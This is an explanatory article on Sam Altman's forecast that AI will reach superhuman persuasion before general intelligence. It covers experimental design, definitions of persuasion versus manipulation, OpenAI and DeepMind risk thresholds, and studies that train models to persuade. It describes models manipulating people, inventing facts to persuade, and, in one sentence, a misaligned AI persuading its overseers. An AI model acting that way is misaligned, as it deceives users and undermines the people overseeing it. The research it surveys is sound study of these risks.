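# Superhuman persuasion by AI: the prediction that it comes before general intelligence, and the evidence

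## The prediction and how persuasion is measured

Superhuman persuasion would be the ability of an AI system to change what people believe, prefer or do more effectively than human persuaders can, through communication and without force. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X on 25 October 2023 that he expected AI "to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". A copy of the post on the University of Birmingham's web page *Super-persuasive AI* shows 3.7 million views.

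The post is one sentence long and contains no argument. Altman gave no dates and defined neither "superhuman" nor "general intelligence". Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, noted for Fox News eight days later that Altman also did not explain what the strange outcomes might be. The people Lee asked for comment disagreed about whether the forecast had already come true, and both views could be right because Altman had set no test for it. Aiden Buzzetti, who runs a political group called the Bull Moose Project, saw nothing superhuman in chatbots that still invented books and articles. Phil Siegel, the founder of a centre for disaster preparedness, thought that some AI technology had already reached that level.

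Altman has since described two ways AI might persuade people. At a TIME magazine event in December 2023, he imagined an AI that reads everything a person has ever written online and then, at exactly the right moment, sends that person one tailored message that changes how they see the world. Nearly two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he described a slower process in which the whole world talks to one model and the model "subtly convinces you of something" without anyone having intended it. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right. Neither description gives a reason why persuasive AI should arrive before general intelligence, so anyone assessing the forecast has to reconstruct the reasoning.

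### Two claims in one sentence

Altman makes a claim about ability, that AI will persuade better than humans do, and a claim about order, that this will happen well before AI is superhuman at general intelligence. If AI surpassed humans at persuasion and at everything else in the same month, he would be right about ability but wrong about order.

General intelligence here means competence across the whole range of cognitive tasks that people can do, and being superhuman at it is a demanding standard. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The words "most" and "economically valuable" exclude many tasks. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's broader definition of superintelligence as "any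 intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all ...". Altman's phrase seems closer to Bostrom's definition.

If so, superhuman persuasion could hardly arrive later than superhuman general intelligence, because persuasion is presumably one of Bostrom's domains, and a superintelligence in his sense would out-persuade people almost by definition. The forecast could more easily be wrong about "well before", and Altman didn't say how many years he meant.

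Altman predicted what AI would be "capable" of, and a system could be capable of superhuman persuasion but change few minds because few people listen to it. Experiments that compare AI with human persuaders bear directly on the claim about capability. They cannot show on their own whether superhuman persuasion came before general intelligence, because that also requires a judgement about how general AI's abilities were when it first outperformed people.

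Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers, in experiments run largely from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They point out that contests of persuasion decide a great deal in a society, including elections, legislation and which charities receive money. If machines argue better than the best human advocates, a campaign could win because it has the strongest AI system, even when a rival has a better case. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the systems could still decide which positions their models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that cheap, skilled advocacy could help a small charity or a group of local activists against richer opponents. An AI system with bad aims could also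 use persuasion on the people who oversee it.

### Language models, prompts and post-training

The persuaders in these experiments are large language models, programs that have learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next. They write a reply one word at a time, adding each new word to the text they use to predict the next.

The model learns from data rather than from rules written by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the first stage, pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples. When it makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model contains a lot of information about language and the world, but it is not yet good at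 conversation.

Post-training is further training after a model's initial training. Developers may show the model examples to imitate, or have it produce answers and reward the ones people prefer. Both methods change the model's weights, so the new behavior persists. Most post-training aims to make models helpful or accurate, but researchers can also use it to make them persuasive if they have records of which conversations changed people's attitudes. This is one reason Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example transcripts. They withheld the rest under the AI Security Institute's policy because the transcripts often contain personal data and, combined with the measured attitude changes, could serve as training data for a persuasion model.

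A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. It can be a user's question, or a standing instruction that whoever runs the chatbot places ahead of the conversation, where the user does not see it. In a persuasion experiment, the researchers write that instruction, which names the position to argue for and often a strategy. An information prompt, for instance, tells the model to persuade by giving many facts and pieces of evidence. Changing a prompt takes almost no effort and does not alter the model's weights, but models do not follow prompts exactly. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to keep their messages near a certain length, some wrote too much and others too little, and the team had to reset the target every day to bring the average to the length they wanted.

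Persuasion experiments test particular models with particular prompts, and a different prompt may make the same model more or less persuasive.

### How a persuasion experiment works

The simplest way to measure persuasion is to ask people what they think before and after they talk to a persuader. Most of the experimental design exists to deal with the problems with this comparison.

Hackenburg and colleagues' study shows the standard parts. They recruited people through Prolific, a website where researchers find and pay survey participants. In three of the four experiments each participant first rated a policy position on three scales from 0 to 100, and the average of the three was that person's attitude. Software then assigned the participant at random, on arrival, to a persuader or to a control group. The conversation took place by text and ran for two to ten turns, a turn being one message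 from the participant and one reply. Afterwards the participant answered the same three questions again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, which limits the part that opinions about AI can play in the result. (It also makes the experiment unlike most everyday use of chatbots, where people know what they are talking to.)

Random assignment makes the groups comparable. If participants chose their own persuader, those who are curious or easily swayed might mostly choose the same kind. Random assignment spreads these people evenly across the groups, apart from chance differences, and does the same for traits that nobody measured.

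The control group is there because ratings move on their own. People asked the same question twice rarely give exactly the same answer, and a quarter of an hour spent typing may shift their mood or attention. An active control is a comparison group that has a conversation of the same kind on an unrelated topic. In this study its members chatted with ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about something neutral and non-political. Whatever rating twice and chatting with a machine do to people, they do to this group too, and subtraction takes it out:

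persuasive effect = average change in the persuaded group − average change in the control group

The result is in percentage points (pp). One percentage point is one point on the 0–100 scale for attitudes, and one per cent of the people or money involved for behaviour. In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children, so one percentage point was one penny per participant.

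### An invented example

In this made-up example, eight people rate the statement "Bus travel should be free for everyone under 25". Participant A answers the three questions with 35, 40 and 45, which average 40. After talking to a chatbot that argues for free buses, A answers 50, 52 and 57, which average 53. The table gives the averages for all eight.

| Participant (invented) | Conversation | Before | After | Change |
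|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | chatbot argues for free buses | 40 | 53 | +13 |
| B | chatbot argues for free buses | 62 | 70 | +8 |
| C | chatbot argues for free buses | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| D | chatbot argues for free buses | 53 | 68 | +15 |
| E | neutral chat | 48 | 50 | +2 |
| F | neutral chat | 30 | 33 | +3 |
| G | neutral chat | 71 | 70 | −1 |
| H | neutral chat | 35 | 39 | +4 |

The persuaded group's average rises from 45 to 54, a change of 9 points. The control group's average rises from 46 to 48, a change of 2. The persuasive effect is the difference between these changes, 9 − 2 = 7 percentage points.

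The 7 pp figure is an average shift, not the share of people who changed their minds. C did not move at all, D moved by 15 points, and only A crossed the midpoint from opposing free buses to supporting them. The figure also does not measure how the chatbot persuaded people. A chatbot that reached 7 pp by inventing statistics would score the same as one that used sound evidence, although the first would be manipulating people, which means influencing them by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement.

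A third group of invented participants talks to a human persuader and rises by 5 points. The human's effect is 5 − 2 = 3 pp, so the chatbot's advantage is 7 − 3 = 4 pp. The control group is needed to show that either persuader works at all, but not to compare them, since 9 − 5 gives the same 4 pp.

Published studies usually replace the plain subtraction with a regression, a statistical model that estimates several influences at once. Subtracting assumes that a one-point gap between the groups at the start carries over in full to the end. A regression estimates from the data how much of it carries over. In the example the persuaded group started 1 point lower and finished 6 points higher, so if nine tenths of the starting gap carries over, the effect is 6 + 0.9 = 6.9 pp. The model that Hackenburg and colleagues used for attitudes looks like this:

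post ~ pre + issue + group + attempt + (1 | persuader) + (1 | persuadee)

In words, the rating after the conversation depends on the rating before it, the issue, the group, and how many conversations the participant had already had. The two terms in brackets account for some persuaders being better than others and some participants being easier to persuade. This matters most when a few persuaders hold many of the conversations. In one experiment, 19 canvassers held 975 conversations, and treating each conversation as if it had a different persuader would make the result look more certain than it is.

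### How sure, how honest, how lasting

The estimate would have been different with a different eight people. A 95% confidence interval shows this uncertainty as a range around the estimate. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated a new range each time, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true effect. For the invented bus study, the range is roughly −3 to 17 pp, which includes zero, so the data are compatible with a chatbot that persuades nobody. With 400 people in each group and the same averages and scatter, the range would shrink to about 6.3 to 7.7 pp. Serious studies in the field therefore need hundreds or thousands of conversations, and a difference of one or two points between persuaders means little without its interval.

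The interval accounts only for chance variation, not for researchers trying a dozen analyses and reporting the one that came out best. Preregistration protects against this. Researchers file their hypotheses, measures and main analyses in a public, dated record before they collect any data, and readers can check the paper against it. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all four of their experiments.

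Dropouts are a less obvious problem, because they can make the groups differ despite the random draw. If people annoyed by a chatbot leave before the second rating, those who remain will look more persuaded than the whole group was. Between 3.5% and 5.0% of the matched participants in the four experiments gave no final answer, and in two experiments the share differed between groups, with fewer people leaving the AI and control conversations. Analysts usually address this by recalculating under pessimistic assumptions. They remove the most persuaded people from the group that kept more of its members until both groups have lost the same share, then check whether the difference remains.

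These measurements are all taken within minutes of the conversation. To find out whether a change persists, researchers need a follow-up, in which they ask the same people, including the control group, the same questions later. A shift that has gone by the next morning would matter little in an election. A follow-up also helps address the suspicion that participants say what they think the researchers want to hear, since politeness is unlikely to explain an answer that is still different months later. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back, typically ten months after the conversation in the first two experiments and about five months after it in the other two. People who had discussed a policy rated it again, and those from the donation experiment received a new £1 and a new choice. The team had not preregistered this follow-up, but they reused the preregistered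 statistical models with the later answer in place of the immediate one, which left them less room to pick a flattering analysis.

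## What would count as superhuman persuasion

An experiment can show that one persuader influenced people more than another. Whether an AI that wins such a comparison is superhuman depends on what counts as persuasion and which humans it has to beat.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion broadly means changing minds or behaviour through communication, without force. Textbooks usually add that it must be intentional. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard account, in which persuasion is intentional, does not coerce, and works through symbols, usually language. Intent is hard to apply to AI because it is unclear what a language model intends, if anything. In the slower of Altman's two scenarios, a model convinces people of something that nobody meant it to, which would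 be influence but not persuasion on the textbook account. A definition based on effects would include this case, and experiments measure effects.

Suppose a landlord wants a tenant to leave. He can show her a cheaper flat nearby, which is persuasion by giving reasons she can inspect. He can falsely tell her that the council is about to demolish the building, which is deception, a form of manipulation. He can also manipulate her without lying, by waiting until a burglary down the street has frightened her and pressing her to sign an agreement to leave that same evening, counting on fear to override her judgement. Or he can threaten to cut off the heating, which is coercion. Threats are also made with words, so "without force" has to rule out threats of force too, and a chatbot that blackmailed people would not count as persuading them.

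Under these definitions, manipulation is a kind of persuasion, and deception is one way to manipulate. King (2026), writing for the AI laboratory Google DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, draws the line slightly differently. She contrasts rational persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people make choices in their own interest, with harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. Each definition combines a method with an outcome, and some cases fit neither. For example, a chatbot might trick a smoker into quitting by inventing a terrifying statistic, or lead someone into a bad investment by reciting accurate but one-sided evidence. Method seems the better test, because a reader can look for it in the transcript, whereas it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

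Researchers have to measure how a model persuades separately from how much it changes people's minds. In nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India, King's colleagues measured both whether a model changed minds and how often it used manipulative tactics. It used them most often when explicitly told to.

Persuasive skill is hard to separate from trickery, even for researchers who try. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course, with the help of an AI's guess. Some also read an explanation of the guess, which the team had told GPT-4o to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The extremely persuasive explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so the team could not vary persuasiveness alone. Participants who read explanations followed the AI more often, both when it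 was right and when it was wrong, and their accuracy did not measurably change.

Persuasion also differs from reach, the number of people a message gets to. A national broadcaster that reads out a dull announcement reaches millions and may change nobody's mind. As a rough rule,

total influence = people who take in the message × average change per person

and superhuman persuasion concerns the change per person.

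### Four standards

There are at least four reasonable answers to the question of which humans a machine must beat. From weak to strong, it could be:

- better than the average layperson, an ordinary survey participant with no training in persuasion;
- better than expert persuaders on average, where an expert has demonstrated skill or long professional experience;
- better than every human tested;
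- able to move almost anyone to almost anything.

The layperson standard is probably too low, since plenty of salespeople presumably meet it and aren't considered superhuman. People usually call a chess program superhuman once it beats the world champion, which suggests the every-human standard. But persuasion has no agreed world ranking, and the most effective preachers, politicians and fraudsters are unlikely to take part in an online study. Of the standards researchers can easily test, the expert standard is therefore probably the only one high enough to count as superhuman. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than experts in text conversations.

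The almost-anyone standard is absolute, while the other three are comparative. If people are as hard to persuade as Tyler Cowen told Altman they are, a machine could be more persuasive than any living human and still leave most listeners' views roughly unchanged.

### Why one standard does not establish the next

Suppose, in an invented study, that AI moves people by 14 pp on average, while human experts average 8 pp. The experts differ among themselves, with a standard deviation of 2 pp. (The standard deviation measures spread: if skill follows a bell curve, about two thirds of experts lie within one standard deviation of the average, here between 6 and 10 pp.) The AI's distance above the average expert is

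(14 − 8) / 2 = 3 standard deviations

If experts' persuasive skill follows a bell curve, about 13 in 10,000 experts would still be more persuasive than an AI three standard deviations above the expert average. That AI would easily meet the expert standard, but it wouldn't be more persuasive than every human.

If 0.135% of experts are more persuasive than the AI, a small study would probably not include any of them. The chance that a sample of 50 experts includes none is 0.99865⁵⁰, or about 93%. With 1,000 experts, it falls to about 26%. Whether an AI is "better than every human tested" therefore depends heavily on how many people were tested, and the standard is easier to meet in a small study.

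The result also depends on how much experts vary. If the standard deviation were 4 pp, the AI would be 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and 668 in 10,000 experts would beat it, or about three in a group of 50. The averages are the same in both versions, so a reader can't tell them apart from the averages alone. Persuasive skill also may not follow a bell curve. If a few people are extraordinarily good, more people will be far above the average than a bell curve would give.

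Chance can also make the AI look worse than it is. Suppose each expert talks to 25 people, whose changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 15 pp. Each expert's measured average then has a random error of about 15 / √25 = 3 pp, which is larger than the real spread of 2 pp between experts. The measured scores would have a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6 pp, and in a group of 50, two or three experts would seem to beat the AI, probably all of them by luck. To test the every-human standard properly, researchers need many conversations per expert and, ideally, a second test of those who seemed to beat the AI.

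The 14 pp is even weaker evidence about whether an AI can persuade almost anyone of almost anything. Like the 7 pp in the bus example, it is an average, so it doesn't show who moved or who changed sides, and people can change a rating without giving anything up. A test of this standard would have to count how many people did something that required a real sacrifice and that they had firmly refused to do, across many subjects. King reports that success at manipulating people in one domain did not predict success in another, and that the AI did worst on health.

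A good study of expert persuaders also tests laypeople, because a job title does not guarantee skill. If the professionals do no better than the laypeople, an AI that beats the professionals has met only the layperson standard.

### Hard cases

A machine might out-persuade an expert only because it can write several paragraphs in the time the expert takes to write one. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. It still seems right to call the unrestricted machine the better persuader, since a campaign that uses it will not slow it down. Chess programs count as superhuman even though they rely on calculating quickly. But the tie helps show whether the machine makes better arguments or just more of them. If speed explains the whole advantage, the machine produces arguments of roughly human quality at a superhuman rate.

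A machine might persuade better than humans in text but worse face to face. A human in the room has a voice, a face and perhaps a shared acquaintance, and an experiment by text message removes these advantages. Such a machine is superhuman at persuasion by text, and should be described that way. Altman's forecast has no such restriction, although the perfectly timed personal message he imagined in December 2023 would presumably be text. The restricted claim is still important because a great deal of persuasion now happens in writing, but it doesn't extend to persuasion in person or by video call.

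A third machine is no better per person than a competent human but talks to millions. Suppose it moves people by 3 percentage points and holds a million conversations, while a brilliant canvasser moves people by 8 points and holds 5,000. The machine shifts opinion by 3,000,000 points in total and the canvasser by 40,000. If people listen, the machine would have far more influence than any individual, but it would not meet any of the comparative standards set by experts, because its advantage is cheap labour. A society might have more reason to worry about this machine than about a slightly better debater that few people use. That is a reason to track both the effect per person and the total effect, but not to give them the same name.

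The hardest case is a machine that wins by inventing facts. This is persuasion, because it changes beliefs through communication, but it is also manipulation. Whatever caused the model to produce a false statistic makes little difference to listeners, who accepted it as a reason and couldn't tell it was false. But the comparison with humans may be unfair. If the canvassers have to stick to the truth and the machine does not, part of its lead comes from the rules. Researchers could give both sides the same rules, or check the claims and see whether the lead remains in conversations without false ones, though those conversations may differ in other ways. If the lead disappears, the machine has a real and dangerous superhuman ability to persuade with falsehoods, but this is poor evidence that it argues better than people do.

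### OpenAI's persuasion levels

Less than two months after Altman's post, his company, OpenAI, wrote its own definition in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023. The framework set out how OpenAI would watch for catastrophic risks in its models and named four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The Decoder, a technology news site, treated Altman's post as foreshadowing the persuasion category.

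OpenAI defined persuasive capability by "the level of human persuasive content that can be commoditized by the model" and set four levels. Strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, and the company was concerned that a model could produce any persuasive content up to its own level at almost no cost.

| Level | What the model's content can do | OpenAI's reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
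| Low | match a low-quality article | such articles are common and have little impact |
| Medium | match "typical human-written content", such as an op-ed from a reputable source or a conversation with a randomly assigned person | comparable to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce" |
| High | match "a country-wide change agent" | it could "dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes" |
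| Critical | "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest" | "a superhuman persuasive threat", useful for controlling states and extracting secrets |

OpenAI used the word "superhuman" only for the Critical level, which is close to the almost-anyone standard. This supports the strictest reading of what Altman said in October, but doesn't prove he meant it that way. Medium corresponds roughly to the layperson standard, but there is no level between Medium and High for a model that beats experts in conversation. A chatbot that outargued every champion debater would be well past Medium, but whether it reached High would depend on what "country-wide change agent" means. The table gives no example, and the phrase seems to combine skill with reach, since changing a country would require persuading many people.

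OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model only if the model scored Medium or below after safeguards, and to continue developing one only if it scored High or below. OpenAI would therefore have had to stop developing a model that still scored Critical on persuasion after safeguards. The company admitted that the thresholds were speculative.

### Why OpenAI dropped the category

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. By then its recent models had reached Medium for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Net new" means that nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available before frontier AI. Harm counts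 as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them need solutions at the level of society.

OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion fails. The most likely one is speed, since opinions tend to shift gradually and voters can change their minds again. Persuasion may also fail on measurability, because researchers can measure how far a model shifts attitudes, but it is much harder to say how large a shift would be catastrophic. Still, the 2023 document had described Critical persuasion as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, and the harm from such a weapon would presumably be severe. OpenAI's argument is stronger for the persuasive ability its models had in 2025 than for the level it had called superhuman.

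OpenAI's rules still cover persuasion in part. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would handle the risk through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The beta version of the framework listed deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access) under persuasion. The 2025 version mentions social engineering under long-range autonomy and deception under undermining safeguards. Both headings are "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds.

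Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was meant to focus on catastrophic risks and was not the whole of the company's safety work. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion was no longer even a research category, and said that including it had been one of the best things about the first version. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for the company's ordinary usage rules.

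OpenAI has since returned to the subject to meet legal requirements. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, an undated document written to meet Californian and European Union rules, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. It defines this as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. The threshold for severe harm is lower here and includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. But OpenAI sets three tiers for each of the other three risks and none for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. That may be true of influence operations, which leave traces across many accounts. Under this approach, however, no persuasion score would by itself delay a release.

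OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it is rewriting the Preparedness Framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Events involving hacking, not persuasion, prompted the announcement.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "critical capability level", a point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The level remains in version 3.1, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. A model reaches it if it is manipulative enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" when people talk to it in certain high-stakes settings, and if more severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Google calls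 this level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially.

Google's definition compares the expected harm with a world without generative AI, rather than comparing the model with human persuaders. A model could therefore meet the definition without being better than a good confidence trickster, if it manipulated enough people in a setting such as finance. A model that beat every living debater on a low-stakes subject such as bus fares could still fall short of it. Google has not said how large a change is "substantial". The April 2026 version introduced lower warning levels for some other risks, but not for manipulation.

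Google also recommends less protection for a manipulative model than for one that could automate AI research. For models that reach the manipulation threshold, it suggests "Security level 2+", the same level as for models that help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. It expects the harm to come more slowly and believes society can defend itself against large-scale misuse, so it does not think very costly security is justified.

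## Why persuasion might come before general intelligence

Altman never explained why persuasion should come first, but other writers have given reasons that would support him. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), published seven months before his post, lists ways AI might persuade better than people do and ways it might persuade worse. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2024), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, used the word "hypersuasion" for AI's power to steer what people think, feel and do. Contributors to the online forum LessWrong have debated whether extremely persuasive AI is plausible. These writers were not defending Altman's order of events, so the argument below is a reconstruction from their points and from how models learn. Altman may have had other reasons.

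It has four premises:

1. Persuading someone in conversation takes language and knowledge, which models acquire early, and does not take long independent work.
2. Training gives models many examples of persuasion and rewards them for it.
3. Speed, breadth, patience, low cost and many copies help a model persuade without deeper insight.
4. Human persuaders set a low mark, because most of them move people only a little.

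If all four are true, AI should pass people at persuasion while it is still worse than them at many other things. Persuasion could be hard and still come before general intelligence, because an AI becomes superhuman at general intelligence only when it passes people on the last of the many cognitive tasks involved. If there were a hundred tasks, persuasion could come sixtieth and Altman might still be right. He would be wrong if persuasion came among the last few, or if AI passed people on most of the tasks at about the same time.

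### Conversation needs language and knowledge

Language models learn from text, so it would not be surprising if they became good at arguing with people long before they could run a laboratory. A model that argues about bus fares for ten turns has to understand what the other person writes, know something about transport, and answer clearly. It can refer back to the whole conversation, and nothing it does has to work out weeks later. Someone who runs a laboratory or builds a company has to pursue a goal for months, notice mistakes and recover from them.

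An early example is Cicero, a program that the technology company Meta presented in November 2022. It plays the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and compete for territory, and it chats with the other players. As Burtell and Woodside describe, Cicero came first in an eight-game online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that it was a machine. Cicero could do nothing outside the game. But winning at Diplomacy also takes good moves, so the result does not show how much of Cicero's success came from persuasion.

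A lot of persuasion takes much longer than a ten-turn chat. A union organiser has to win over colleagues one at a time, keep promises to them and choose the right week for a strike vote. A diplomat relies on a reputation built over decades. Both need trust and planning, and a model may have little of either. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, one reader expected AI systems to end up like human technical advisers, who have quite a bit of influence over decision makers but whom the reader would not call "extremely persuasive". The reader doubted that AI would be extremely persuasive unless it was superintelligent at persuasion or at making decisions.

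Burtell and Woodside add that a model has no body, so it cannot win trust through its manner or speak from experience. For example, a restaurant review means less from something that has never tasted food. Altman partly agrees. He said on the podcast Conversations with Tyler that people trust other people much more than AI, even when they shouldn't, and that patients will want a human doctor even if the AI doctor is better.

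Trust may grow with use, though. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, suggests that people who treat models as assistants, colleagues or romantic partners may come to defer to them. There is some evidence for the early steps. Burtell and Woodside cite a study of Replika, a companion chatbot, whose users fairly quickly felt comfortable telling it intimate details about their lives. Altman also said in the same interview that users consistently named ChatGPT as the technology product they trusted most, even when it made many more errors than it does now. (He sells ChatGPT, so this is not neutral testimony.)

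These replies show that distrust need not last, but they don't show that a model can plan a campaign or lead a movement. The premise is convincing for short conversations but much weaker for leadership, which uses many of the same abilities as general intelligence. There is therefore less reason to expect superhuman persuasion early if "persuasion" is defined broadly.

### Training rewards persuasion

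The text that models learn from contains a great deal of human argument, including speeches, advertisements, court judgments and quarrels on the internet. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite strangers to talk them out of it, and mark the replies that change their minds. An AI that has to deal with people probably needs to learn from this kind of human data. Before Cicero, Meta built a Diplomacy program that learned only by playing against itself, in a version of the game without chat. It was better than humans at the two-player game, but in the full game it did very badly against programs that had learned from human play.

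Post-training pushes models toward persuasion more directly. When developers reward the answers that people prefer, they reward what seems right to the person judging, even when it is wrong. Burtell and Woodside point out that companies have a commercial reason to stop a model from stating obvious falsehoods, but less reason to stop plausible ones that users will not catch. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, predicts that AI will far exceed human persuasion within our lifetimes, and argues that difficulties in training could plausibly leave such systems unreliable about the truth. But training on human approval can also improve accuracy. Burtell and Woodside report that it raised GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, from about 29% to 59%. Rewarding approval only partly rewards persuasion, because a model can please people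 without changing their minds.

Developers could avoid this mismatch by rewarding persuasion itself through reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. But scores for persuasion are noisy and slow to collect. A computer can check a formal proof, while testing whether an argument works requires a person to read it and answer questions, and that person's answers would vary even without the argument.

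Suppose one way of opening a conversation is 1 pp more persuasive than another, and individual changes in attitude have a standard deviation of 15 pp. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 1² ≈ 3,500 conversations

with each opening. At ten minutes per conversation, one comparison takes nearly 1,200 hours of people's time. Reinforcement learning does not have to settle each comparison before moving on, so the noise slows training but does not stop it. It is still a good reason to expect superhuman mathematics before superhuman persuasion. That order would not contradict Altman, who predicted only that persuasion would come before general intelligence.

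Researchers can work around the shortage of human feedback by replacing the human listener with a second model. Cheng and You (2025) did this in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, using Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how to influence a rational person by choosing what information to reveal.

For example, a dealer has 100 used cars, of which 20 are sound. Buyers know this but cannot tell the cars apart, and they will buy a car only if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. The dealer sells no cars if she reveals nothing, and 20 if she publishes a perfect inspection of every car. She can double that to 40, without lying, by using a laxer inspection that passes all the sound cars and a quarter of the 80 unsound ones. Half of the cars that pass are sound, so buyers will buy all of them even if they know exactly how the inspection works. In general, the largest share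 she can sell is the share of sound cars divided by the probability that buyers demand, here 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%.

A contributor to the LessWrong discussion suspected that AI persuasion would often work by highlighting some evidence and ignoring other evidence. If so, training a model to be honest in each sentence would not make it harmless.

Cheng and You trained a small model from Meta's Llama family on about 2,700 examples from datasets of human persuasion. The model argued for a claim, and a larger Llama model acted as the listener, rating its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The small model earned a reward when the listener moved toward supporting the claim. The researchers then tested it on two listener models that were not used in training. The table shows how many points the listeners moved on average over three rounds of argument, for one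 of the two training methods the researchers tried.

| Listening model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (also the listener in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Training made the small model more persuasive to all three listeners, so it had not just learned the quirks of one. But the choice of listener mattered far more than the training. Before training, the small model moved Mistral about six times as far as it moved Llama. The much larger DeepSeek-R1, with no special training in persuasion, moved Llama by 1.27 points.

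The larger weakness is that the listeners were machines. Cheng and You asked 45 people to judge from 149 transcripts whether the listening model's changes of position looked reasonable. Their experiment shows that developers can train for persuasion cheaply, but they did not test whether the trained model could persuade people. Other researchers have trained models on records of how people's attitudes changed, which is a better test.

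### Speed, patience and numbers

Burtell and Woodside describe several advantages that a model would have even if its arguments were no cleverer than a person's. It does not get tired, so it can keep talking to someone most people find exhausting. It is cheap to run, so it can check in as often as it helps, while a doctor who wants a patient to exercise may see the patient only every few months. It can also draft many replies and send only the best one, as a politician might with a team of speechwriters. A single model can also answer questions on most subjects, from pension law to fish stocks, without looking anything up.

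Being cheap to run and easy to copy increases a model's effect on each person only if its operator spends the savings on longer or more frequent conversations. This could matter because *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed and Brown, 2024) attributes the new risk from generative AI to the combination of back-and-forth exchange and prolonged contact.

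Floridi emphasises personalisation, efficiency and predictive power. His main example is the recommender system, a program that chooses which films, posts or news stories a person sees next. Such programs are far from general intelligence, so if they count as superhuman persuaders, Altman is obviously right that superhuman persuasion comes first. But they select messages rather than argue, and Floridi does not compare their effect on each person with a human persuader's. His essay therefore gives better support for the claim that AI's influence is pervasive than for the claim that AI is highly skilled at persuasion.

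Drafting many replies may also take more insight than it seems, because the model has to recognise the best one. Suppose the persuasive effects of a model's possible replies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 pp. If the model could see each reply's true effect, the best of ten drafts would on average beat a typical reply by 1.54 standard deviations, or about 3.1 pp. If its guesses have a correlation of only 0.2 with the true effects, the average gain falls to a fifth of that, or 0.6 pp, and writing 100 drafts raises it to only about 1 pp. Poor guesses are a realistic assumption, since Cheng and You cite a 2024 study in which the persuasiveness scores models gave did not match human judgements well.

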